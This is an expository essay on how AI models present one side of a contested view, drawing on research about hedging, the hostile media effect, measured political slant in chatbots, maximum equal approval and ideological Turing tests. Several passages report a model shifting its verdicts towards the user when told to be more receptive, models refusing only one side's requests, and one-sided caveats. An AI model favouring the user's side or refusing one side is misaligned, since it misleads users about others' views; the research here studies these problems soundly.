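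*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern with COVID-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries and a second study in Britain. Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while stating that uncertainty existed could reduce trust in both.

It is reasonable to lose some trust in an uncertain number, but people could hardly tell from the verbal warning how much trust to lose. When van der Bles and colleagues changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot", people's sense of how uncertain the number was barely changed. In the laboratory experiments, the single words "estimated" and "around" did not make people see a number as any less certain.

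Suppose supporters of the height limit say that it would bring 400 empty plots into use, and published estimates run from 250 to 600. If the AI gives that range, the user can judge how far to trust the figure. If it writes only "an estimated 400 plots", she may not notice the uncertainty, and if it writes "the figure is uncertain", she may dismiss a fairly good estimate. The AI can give a range only when somebody has made the estimates, and a range doesn't help with a claim such as "a street ought to feel like a place where people know each other".

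### Hedging towards someone who disagrees

In a disagreement, a hedge can show that the speaker is willing to listen. Yeomans and colleagues (2020) studied *conversational receptiveness*, the use of language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. Speakers seem more receptive when they hedge their own claims, stress points of agreement, acknowledge the other person's perspective and phrase things positively. The researchers found that receptive speakers were more persuasive and their disagreements escalated less.

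Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, applied the idea to language models. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected replies by people and by models that told the poster they were. Models then rewrote each reply to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The 200 participants rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. The rewritten model replies scored only 0.13 points higher, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive.

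These rewrites changed much more than hedges, and participants only predicted who would listen. The speaker was also softening criticism of the reader. When a model explains the case for height limits, the nearest equivalent is the rebuttal, because there the model disagrees with someone. A receptive rebuttal might be "Critics worry that a low limit could mean fewer people on the street." If the model instead hedges the supporters' points and states the rebuttals flatly, as in "Low buildings *may* keep residents in touch with the street. However, a low limit *means* fewer people on the street", it makes the critics sound better informed without giving any evidence for their claims.

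Isley and colleagues also found that asking for a change of tone can change the content. They compared a model's verdicts on the same quarrel told by the user and told in the third person. On their scale, 0.5 means the user's perspective made no difference, and higher scores mean the model favoured the user. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive moved its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model reached its verdict first and then revised the tone, the score was 0.48. An explanation might likewise keep its content if the model wrote out what supporters believe before softening any wording.

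Outside the laboratory, the effect of hedges seems to depend on the setting. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) counted hedges in two collections of arguments. The first contained about 5,300 short debate arguments, each judged by 15 to 17 people as fit or unfit for a speech. Each extra hedge was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the share of favourable judgements. In the second, which contained 11,567 comments from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, each extra hedge was associated with 3 per cent higher odds of success.

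Both effects are tiny, and neither shows that the hedges caused the difference. Longer forum comments have room for more hedges, and their length may be what persuades. But the contrast fits the research on receptiveness. Hedges may help when two people who disagree are talking to each other, and may do slight harm when someone is judging an argument on its own. A user who asks for the supporters' case is closer to the second situation.

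### Hedged answers from AI models

Developers have a good reason to want some hedging. People tend to trust a model too much when it sounds too sure, as the title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) suggests. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues suggested that training contributes to this overconfidence, because people prefer confident answers and developers train models on those preferences.

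But hedging can reduce reliance without improving judgement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept a model's answers, without making them more accurate. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and users accept 90 answers more or less at random. About 72 of those will be right. If the model hedges every answer and users accept only 70, about 56 will be right. The users accept fewer wrong answers, but the proportion of right ones is still 80 per cent.

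Now suppose the model hedges only the 30 answers it is least sure of, and 15 of them are wrong. A user who accepts only the other 70 gets 65 right answers, or 93 per cent. The hedges help because they are more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

Even detailed signals of doubt don't always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on signals attached to different parts of an AI answer. Signals on single *tokens* (words or pieces of words) made people agree with the model more but didn't help them detect its errors. Signals on the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final decisions. Signals on the relations expressed in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the model's account of where it might be wrong.

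These experiments isolate one signal at a time, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that real conversations mix many signals, some of which work against each other. Citations, for example, can increase trust even when they give a claim little support. The experiments also measured whether people accepted or checked a model's answers, not what they learned about someone else's view.

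### Informative and routine qualifications

The University of Oxford's *Textual Example* on over-hedging shows students two versions of a passage about Plato. One hedges almost everything and seems vague. The other hedges some claims and states others confidently, so the reader can see how good the evidence is for each. An explanation of the height limit can go wrong in the same way:

> Low buildings may keep residents in touch with the street. Low roofs can arguably let sunlight reach pavements. One limit for every plot could potentially stop landowners from leaving land empty.

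Here is a version with more informative qualifications, supposing that supporters expect a few landowners to keep waiting and that no city has measured the effect:

> Supporters argue that low buildings keep residents in touch with the street and let sunlight reach pavements. They also say that setting the same height limit on every plot usually stops landowners from leaving land empty, though no city has measured this.

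In the first version, the writer could swap the three hedges without changing what the reader learns. They make all three claims seem equally doubtful, although the point about sunlight is mostly geometry. In the second version, "usually" is the supporters' own word, and the closing remark identifies the claim that lacks evidence. That remark would be false if it were about the sunlight claim, because anyone can measure a shadow.

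## Whether readers find the answer fair

An accurate remark such as "no city has measured this" can still annoy a supporter of height limits, who may ask why the critics' claims get no such remark. An opponent may ask why the same answer gave supporters so much space. Experiments with news coverage show that people on opposite sides often find the same report slanted against them, so neither complaint alone is strong evidence that the answer is unfair. Comparing how a model treats opposite requests is more informative.

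### Two sides watching the same news

In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were generally pro-Arab, and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. The table gives each group's average judgements.

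| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that seemed favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that seemed unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues proposed two reasons. People who are sure most of the good evidence supports their side will think equal treatment is too kind to their opponents. The two sides may also notice and remember different things, which would explain why the pro-Israeli students thought there were twice as many references unfavourable to Israel as the pro-Arab students did.

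The same reasons could explain complaints about an AI answer. A supporter of height limits might remember six objections when the answer contained three, which anyone can check by counting. But if she thinks the critics' arguments are too weak to deserve equal space, counting won't show whether she is right.

The neutral students' average was 3.8, so they also saw some bias against Israel. The coverage may have been slanted that way, or these students may have been biased themselves. Partisans who said they knew more about the crisis saw more bias, so ignorance doesn't explain their complaints.

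People who care less about a dispute may not react this way. The researchers who ran the 1982 experiment had telephoned 160 voters three days before the 1980 US presidential election. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair, but of those who saw favouritism, 89 per cent thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates to rate particular articles, and the pattern disappeared. Few of these people felt strongly, and the contest was over. Most readers would probably judge an answer about building heights just as calmly, though someone opposing a planned tower next door might not.

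Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, combined 46 results from 23 studies in which people on opposite sides rated the same material. The two sides' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). With a gap that large, the average person on one side rates the material as more favourable to the other side than about three-quarters of that side do. An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim, whose methods Krismer criticised, found a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.296, equivalent to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations.

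If a report really leans one way, both sides may agree on the direction, but the side it leans against usually sees a stronger lean. This is the *relative* hostile media effect. So a developer who gets complaints from both sides can't conclude that an answer is balanced, because a moderately slanted answer could produce them too.

### How slanted AI answers seem

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how slanted AI answers seem to readers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the United States judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which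 seemed the least slanted.

Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The hostile media effect of the Beirut study alone would have led Democrats to think the answers favoured Republicans. They saw a slant towards their own side instead, so something in the answers probably caused it. The Republicans' stronger reaction fits the relative hostile media effect.

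One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition because execution leaves no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

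Readers found the neutral answers less biased and better in quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. But these answers also contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Readers may have liked hearing both sides or may have liked the cautious tone, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that slanted their way higher than other people did. But both groups, as well as independents, rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones.

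In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
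|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". Gemini usually gave both sides in one answer, while Grok usually gave only one. The sides Grok chose came close to evening out over many questions, but someone who asked it a single question would probably have seen only one side.

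These figures depend heavily on how the Post ran the test. It told the models to write no more than 30 words, in language suitable for a 14-year-old, which left little room for opposing arguments. A critic repeated the test for *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* (2026) and got similar results with the Post's instructions. Without the word limit, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 per cent, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34 per cent.

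The critic then dropped questions built around a fringe position, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and kept only those on which at least 30 per cent of each party took the expected side. On these, GPT-5.5 gave left-leaning arguments alone 16 per cent of the time and arguments for both sides 81 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides every time.

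When the critic had AI models grade the same answers more strictly, they found at least some preference for the left in 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers, although they found that only 21 per cent failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. An answer can include both sides and still favour one through its framing, hedges or concessions.

### When the user has asked for one side

All these studies used questions about an issue rather than requests for one side's case. The Post's method would count an answer with only arguments against the death penalty as left only, even if the user had asked for the case against it. If half the requests were for left-wing cases and half for right-wing ones, a model that gave each user only the requested case would score 50 per cent left only, 50 per cent right only and zero for both sides. It would look worse than Grok on this measure, even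 though it treated all users alike.

Readers' preference for neutral answers may not extend to requests for one side's case. Someone who asks whether to abolish the death penalty has reason to distrust an answer that leaves out half the arguments, but someone who asks for the abolitionists' case expects that omission and may find "this is a complex issue requiring careful consideration" evasive. Nobody seems to have tested whether people still prefer balance after asking for one side.

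Other findings suggest that readers who dislike a view will probably be quicker than its holders to call a plain account of it propaganda, while holders will probably be quicker to notice the objections. Preference can show in hedges and concessions as well as in the choice of arguments, so a developer has to check both.

### Unequal caveats

Suppose one user asks a model for the case for a three-storey limit, and another asks it for the case against. The model gives each user three arguments but handles the two requests differently. The counts are invented.

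| | Case for the limit | Case against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the requested view | 3 | 3 |
| Arguments followed by a rebuttal | 3 | 0 |
| Arguments with a hedge that holders wouldn't use | 2 | 0 |
| Words spent on the requested view | 75 | 110 |
| Words spent on objections | 50 | 10 |

Objections take up 50 of the 125 words (40 per cent) in the case for the limit and 10 of the 120 words (about 8 per cent) in the case against it. A reader of both answers would see six arguments against the limit, three in the case against it and three as rebuttals in the case for it. The same reader would see only three arguments for the limit, plus the ten words of objection that end the case against it.

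An answer that rebuts only one side's arguments is biased even if every sentence in it is true. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that people can deceive with true statements alone, for example by leaving out key facts, choosing convenient examples or questioning the credibility of some sources. One-sided rebuttals have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists "asymmetric coverage", personal opinions and charged language among the most common forms of bias in the company's own models.

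Neither user can detect the difference, because each sees only one answer. A reviewer could defend either answer, since the supporters' case looks careful and the opponents' case looks helpful. Fisher, Appel and colleagues make a similar point about refusals in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). Each refusal may seem cautious, but a model that refuses only one side's requests is biased as a whole.

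The model could correct the imbalance by rebutting all six arguments or none of them. Either would be even-handed, but interleaving rebuttals with all six arguments may leave both users with a poor grasp of the view they asked about.

Unequal counts can also be fair. If the supporters' case included a false figure and the opponents' didn't, the model would be right to correct only the supporters' case. Giving the cases for and against vaccination the same number of corrections would be false balance.

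Someone also has to decide which requests are opposites. The opposite of a three-storey limit could be no limit or a ten-storey limit, and some objections to no limit don't apply to a limit of ten storeys. One pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A developer has better evidence if rebuttals appear mainly in the answers for one side across many pairs and repeated attempts.

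### An answer that both sides would accept

Stray proposes a way to choose between possible answers to a controversial question. The method formalises a Wikipedia policy that asks editors to describe a dispute in a way that all the major participants can agree presents their views accurately. People on each side read an answer and say whether it fairly represents their view, given that it may represent other views too. They don't have to like the answer or wish they had written it. The best answer has *maximum equal approval*, meaning that the same share of each side approves and that this share is as high as possible.

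Suppose a user asks whether cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and a developer surveys supporters and opponents of the limit about five possible answers. The approval rates are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A. The case for the limit, with one line for critics | 95% | 45% |
| B. The case for the limit, with a rebuttal after each point | 40% | 80% |
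| C. Both cases at equal length | 62% | 62% |
| D. A remark that the question is complicated | 35% | 35% |
| E. Both cases at equal length, with an example for each argument | 70% | 64% |

Answer A has the highest average approval, at 70 per cent, but more than half of the opponents think it misrepresents them. C and D each get equal approval from both sides, but C is better because more people on each side accept it. Stray's rule therefore requires high approval as well as equal approval, since otherwise a model could satisfy it with an empty answer that everyone disliked equally.

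The rule is ambiguous about answer E. More supporters and more opponents accept E than accept C, but E's approval rates on the two sides differ by six points. If the rates must be exactly equal, C wins, although both sides prefer E. Stray also describes the best answer as having the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which suggests comparing the lower of the two rates for each answer. E then wins with 64 per cent. This version seems more sensible, since surveys would rarely produce identical rates.

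Under maximum equal approval, an answer can be very persuasive as long as people on each side agree that it represented them fairly. Stray rejects a simpler idea, that a fair model never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but such a model would learn to hide good arguments, and might even lie, to stop people from changing their views.

The method has to begin with a list of sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks a survey may be able to handle only three to five groups. Whoever draws up the list has a lot of influence over the result. If the survey leaves out people who want a ten-storey limit, the winning answer may not reflect their view at all. On a bitter dispute such as the war in Gaza, the hostile media effect may keep approval low even for the best possible answer. Stray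 suggests approval might reach only 20 per cent on each side.

Nobody can survey people about every question users ask, so Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say. This was a weak point in 2025, when AI models' ratings of political bias often differed from the American public's, according to Hall. Hall objected to companies using their own models as judges for this reason, and because the public is unlikely to trust the results.

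Stray's rule is a default for controversial questions, and it would give the wrong result if a developer applied it unchanged to requests for one side's case. Opponents of the limit would be right to say that the supporters' case doesn't represent their view, and the developer would have to add the opponents' arguments until it did. The answer would turn into C or E, which the user didn't ask for.

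A modified rule would work better. Supporters of the limit would judge the model's case for it, opponents would judge the case against it, and the developer would check whether approval was high and similar in both groups. If 45 per cent of supporters but 80 per cent of opponents accepted the account of their own view, unequal caveats would be one likely explanation.

### Whether a model can be neutral at all

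Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. Their philosophical argument is that every way of handling a political question favours somebody. Even a moderate answer takes a position, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Their technical argument is that models learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and that chance can make a single answer biased even if the model is neutral on average.

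They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, and suggest eight ways to do it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system, and one to all the systems in use. They assess each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control (the user's freedom to get the information she chooses). The last column lists the qualities they think each approach lacks.

| Approximation | How it works | What it lacks |
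|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model says something related without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model gives all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking | User control |
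| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares her leanings | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different views | Safety, clarity |

An answer that makes the case a user asked for, and says at the start that it is doing so, is closest to output transparency because it tells the reader that the text takes a side. Fisher and colleagues rate this approach lower on fairness, and a single answer of this kind does favour one side. Much of the unfairness goes away if the model explains the opposite view just as well to anyone who asks.

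Uniform neutrality also matters here, so a user who hates height limits should get the same account of the supporters' reasons as a user who likes them. If the model guessed the first user's opinion from earlier messages and added rebuttals to please her, it would move towards reflective neutrality, and she would learn less about the people she disagrees with.

The argument from impossibility is strongest against anyone who claims that an answer has no point of view. It is weaker against Stray, who accepts that AI systems can't be free of values and asks only whether people feel fairly represented, although choosing which groups to ask is itself a political decision. It matters least when a user asks the model to explain one view. The model's task is then to report that side correctly, and to take equal care with the other side when somebody asks, rather than to find a midpoint between supporters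 and opponents of the limit. A developer can check both the accuracy and the equal care without first defining a neutral position.

### Whose approval matters

When an AI is asked to explain a view, the approval of people who hold that view matters most, because they know which reasons are theirs. A supporter of height limits can say that the answer left out her main reason or added a doubt she doesn't have. The survey question has to be whether the answer states what she believes and why, not whether she likes it, because she might prefer a flattering version with better arguments than she has ever used, or dislike an accurate one that ends with objections.

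Opponents of the view can also help, since they are likely to spot a false figure that supporters repeat without checking, or an opening that doesn't say the view is disputed. But a developer shouldn't try to make them approve of the answer as a whole. Many would prefer more rebuttals, and a model trained on their ratings could end up adding an objection to every point.

Undecided readers are often the people who made the request. They can say whether the answer was clear, gave them what they asked for or left them feeling pushed towards a conclusion, but usually not whether it was accurate, since they asked because they didn't know the view. Their trust is also a poor guide if words such as "balance" and "complex" are enough to raise it, because a model can add those words without representing anyone's view better. The Beirut study gives another reason not to treat people without a side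 as the measure of fairness, since the neutral students' rating was much closer to the pro-Israeli group's than to the pro-Arab group's.

When a view is false, the approval of the people who hold it shouldn't decide everything. Parents who believe that vaccines cause autism will probably object to an answer that begins by saying vaccines don't. In Harrison's article, Hall accepts that matters of fact or principle may sometimes have to outweigh how slanted an answer seems. The developer can keep the opening sentence and ask these parents only whether the reasons that follow are the ones they would give.

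## Testing whether a view has been presented faithfully

A developer can check a model's account of a view by asking people who hold the view whether the reasons given are theirs. A better-known check is the *ideological Turing test*, in which someone speaks as if they held a view and people who actually hold it try to spot the impostor. Most test-takers have been humans posing as their political or religious opponents. Their results show that deciding whether someone has passed is harder than it sounds.

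### Caplan's challenge

In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea in a June 2011 post on Econlib. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but not vice versa. Caplan, a libertarian, disagreed and pointed out that the claim could be tested.

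Caplan proposed to enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, who didn't take the bet. Caplan expected to win because economists learn Krugman's views as part of their degree, while Krugman would have had to study libertarian views in his spare time.

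Caplan thought that passing the test was "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also concluded that a position is less likely to be right if someone can explain it correctly and still rejects it. When a model has to explain a view, all that matters is the more modest claim that anyone who can pass knows what the view's holders say.

### How well people imitate their opponents

Leah Libresco, a blogger who was then an atheist, ran the test on religion that summer. Fifteen people answered questions as Christians, and readers guessed which of them really were Christian. According to *Christian Round Winners*, Libresco's imitation convinced 78 per cent of the 93 Christian judges, slightly more than the most convincing real Christian. The table averages the published scores, leaving out one writer who claimed to be both Christian and atheist.

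| Share of judges who thought the writer was Christian | Christian judges | Atheist judges |
|---|---|---|
| Eight real Christians | 59% | 53% |
| Six atheists posing as Christians | 49% | 55% |

Christian judges found the real Christians somewhat more convincing than the imitators, but atheist judges found the imitators slightly more convincing. This is a good reason to let only people who hold a view decide who passes as holding it. Libresco followed this rule when naming the winners, as she explained in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012).

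The imitators did worse the next year. In *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), the top three places went to real Christians, who each convinced at least 85 per cent of Christian judges. Two atheists convinced 68 and 60 per cent, and no other atheist convinced more than 38. But two other real Christians convinced only 35 and 21 per cent. The entrants and judges were volunteers on a blog, and many judges stopped before reaching the later entries.

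Academic studies have used more people and less demanding tasks. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. Half wrote as a member of the other party, and all could earn a bonus for convincing readers. Another 746 people each judged whether 16 statements were genuine. They did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

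The imitations weren't perfect. A statistical program that looked for patterns in the wording could identify about 70 per cent of the statements correctly, but people didn't notice the differences. They also couldn't ask questions, which Caplan's judges would have been able to do, and an imitator has few chances to make a mistake in 100 words on a well-known party.

*The straw man effect* (2022), by Mike Yeomans, reported a less encouraging result. Americans on both sides of the debate over Obama's health care law tried to give the most common arguments for and against it, but had limited success imitating their opponents. Politically sophisticated people described their own side better, but not the other side. People may need to know more to imitate someone's opinion of a health care law than of a party, because the law is more technical.

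Yeomans found that imitations were generally less extreme than genuine arguments, but a 1972 study by Dawes and colleagues found exaggeration. Econlib reports that hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of 40 hawkish statements written by doves, but only 11 of 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected about as many statements by hawks as by fellow doves (9 and 8 of 40). Imitations can err in either direction, so a developer who corrected a model only for exaggeration might miss cases where it understates a view.

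In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) measured agreement with arguments instead of asking judges to spot impostors. They asked 600 people in Britain to write three reasons that someone on each side of a dispute about veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated view rated it at least as high as the average rating they gave their own side's genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

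| Imitators | Posing as | Holders' rating of genuine reasons | Holders' rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.5 | 4.5 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.0 | 5.8 | 71% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 5.1 | 4.9 | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 5.2 | 5.0 | 66% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.6 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 6.0 | 5.2 | 54% |

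Some genuine reasons must also fall below their own side's average, so a pass rate of 71 per cent may be close to what someone who holds the view would achieve. The comparison with genuine reasons matters. When Brand and colleagues counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell to 32 per cent because non-vegans are lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans give, not because the vegans had imitated them badly.

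### What counts as a pass

Suppose judges see pairs of texts, one by a real supporter of a three-storey limit and one by a model writing as a supporter, and pick the genuine one in each pair. If they can't tell the difference, they will be right half the time. In a trial of 100 pairs they are right 54 times. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion *p* from *n* choices is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

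which here is 0.54 ± 0.098, or about 44 to 64 per cent. The judges may be guessing, or they may be able to spot the model more than three times in five. The trial is too small to declare either a pass or a failure.

A score that is "not significantly different from 50 per cent" should therefore not be enough to pass, because anyone can get one by recruiting few judges. A developer should decide beforehand how much detection to tolerate, say 55 per cent, and declare a pass only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. This would take about 400 choices even if the judges were right exactly half the time. With 1,000 choices, a score of 54 per cent has an interval of about 51 to 57. The judges are then almost certainly noticing a little, and the developer still can't be sure that detection is under the limit.

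The formula also assumes the choices are independent. If ten judges all see the same ten pairs, one clumsy imitation can add ten correct choices, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The success rate expected from guessing depends on the test. In Caplan's chat room, a voter picking at random among six people would catch him 17 per cent of the time. When judges see one text at a time, as in Libresco's test, the share they believe is hard to interpret by itself, because some judges believe nearly everything. Mastroianni and colleagues allowed for this with a measure called *d*′ (d-prime). It takes the share of genuine texts and the share of imitations that judges call genuine, converts each to a position on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. Zero means that judges can't tell the two apart. In Libresco's first test, Christian judges on average called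 59 per cent of genuine texts and 49 per cent of imitations genuine, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.23. That is equivalent to being right about 55 per cent of the time, a much less dramatic result than an atheist fooling 78 per cent of Christians.

### Why rebuttals give an imitation away

A supporter of height limits doesn't follow each of her reasons with a rebuttal or caveat. If a model submitted the interleaved version of the three-storey case as a supporter's own statement, most judges would probably recognise by the end of the first point that a supporter hadn't written it.

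People make subtler versions of this mistake. When they pose as someone from the other side, they tend to give the arguments that matter to their own. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, took up Caplan's challenge and wrote as a liberal. In *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* (2011), the physicist Sean Carroll thought the attempt was all right, but reported that Somin admitted his liberal sometimes seemed more concerned with disputing libertarianism than with making a positive case. When Caplan judged Libresco's entries, he took dwelling on the problem of evil as a sign that an atheist was fake. He wrote on Econlib (2011) that this argument probably weighs heavily on Christians, but that he had rarely heard atheists make much of it.

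Many participants in Brand and colleagues' study added sarcastic or insulting remarks about the people they were imitating. Others slipped into the third person, writing "they might be scared of needles" instead of "I am scared of needles". The researchers removed the insults and changed the pronouns before anyone rated the reasons, so the pass rates measure whether participants knew the other side's reasons, not whether they could write consistently as someone who held the view.

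A model explaining a view isn't pretending to hold it, so its explanation can be accurate and still fail a test of imitation. "Supporters say that low buildings keep residents in touch with the street" may be perfectly accurate, but it fails because it attributes the view to other people. An opening frame and the closing block of objections that Anthropic requires also fail, though neither misstates what supporters think. The test can show that an answer contains material a holder wouldn't have written, but whether that material belongs in an explanation depends on how it affects the reader.

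A developer can still use the test by editing answers as Brand and colleagues edited theirs. She would remove the frame, the attributions and the rebuttals, put the rest in the first person, and give it to supporters alongside genuine statements. This shows whether the model can state the view accurately, but not whether interleaving is harmful, because removing the rebuttals makes the interleaved and end-placement versions of the three-storey case nearly identical. She should keep the hedges, because they change the view itself.

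### Asking holders whether the account is right

A simpler test is to show the answer, undisguised, to people who hold the view and ask whether it states what they believe. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wants Claude to be able to pass the ideological Turing test, and eWeek's *Anthropic* describes the aim as an account that people with the view would agree represents them.

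People who hold a view can say whether they recognise an account of it as what their side says, and separately whether they endorse it as their own opinion. A supporter who cares only about sunlight may recognise the argument about neighbours without sharing it. If most holders recognise a reason but few endorse it, the model has probably repeated a slogan or the opinion of a vocal minority.

Rating reasons one at a time doesn't show what the account leaves out, so the developer also has to ask people who hold the view what they would add. Some groups readily agree with anything on their side, as the vegans did, so supporters should also rate an account written by a fellow supporter. If 70 per cent of them endorse the model's account, that result is poor when 90 per cent endorse the supporter's account, but excellent when 68 per cent do.

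People who hold a view may still accept an account that flatters it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Brand and colleagues quote, advised restating an opponent's position so well that she says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." That works as long as only the wording has improved. If the model has supplied a better reason, a holder may adopt it and report that it was hers all along. An imitation test offers some protection, because judges may be suspicious if a supposedly ordinary holder of the view argues like a professor. In a recognition test, the developer could ask the holder whether she had this reason before she read the account.

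### Steelmen and iron men

The purpose of steelmanning is to find better reasons for a view. Someone choosing between policies needs the best argument for each, whoever thought of it. Multicore writes in *Ideological Turing Tests* that steelmanning has a similar motivation to the ideological Turing test but works differently. In *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) recommend asking a model to steelman when a decision is costly and depends on many assumptions, though they present this as a principle for writing prompts, not as evidence that it works.

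A steelman can misinform someone who wants to know why her neighbours support a height limit. If most of them find tall buildings ugly, and the model argues from the cost of maintaining lifts, she may find at the planning meeting that nobody has thought about lifts. Brand and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for reasons a person "might give" rather than for good reasons. They argue that understanding opponents means knowing the range of reasons, good and bad, that those opponents actually have.

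The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call improving someone's argument *iron manning*, and think it can be a fallacy. Their main example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) is a television interview with Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, who denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, had the facts right. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan, a different and more defensible claim, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. Improving Cantor's argument made Stahl look as if she had attacked something he never said.

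A model can do the same to the critics of height limits. If they tell the neighbours that ugliness is a matter of taste, a user who has read only about lifts will think the critics have missed the point.

Aikin and Casey accept some improvements to other people's arguments. A teacher who turns a student's vague complaint about a philosopher into a proper objection helps him argue better next time. Improving an argument becomes a fallacy when, for example, it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man, or when the argument isn't worth the time it takes to repair. By this standard, a model may offer a stronger argument as long as it doesn't attribute it to the people who hold the view. It could say, "Supporters mostly object to how tall buildings look. A stronger argument, which few of them make, is the cost of lifts." That would satisfy both the curious user and the one deciding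 how to vote.

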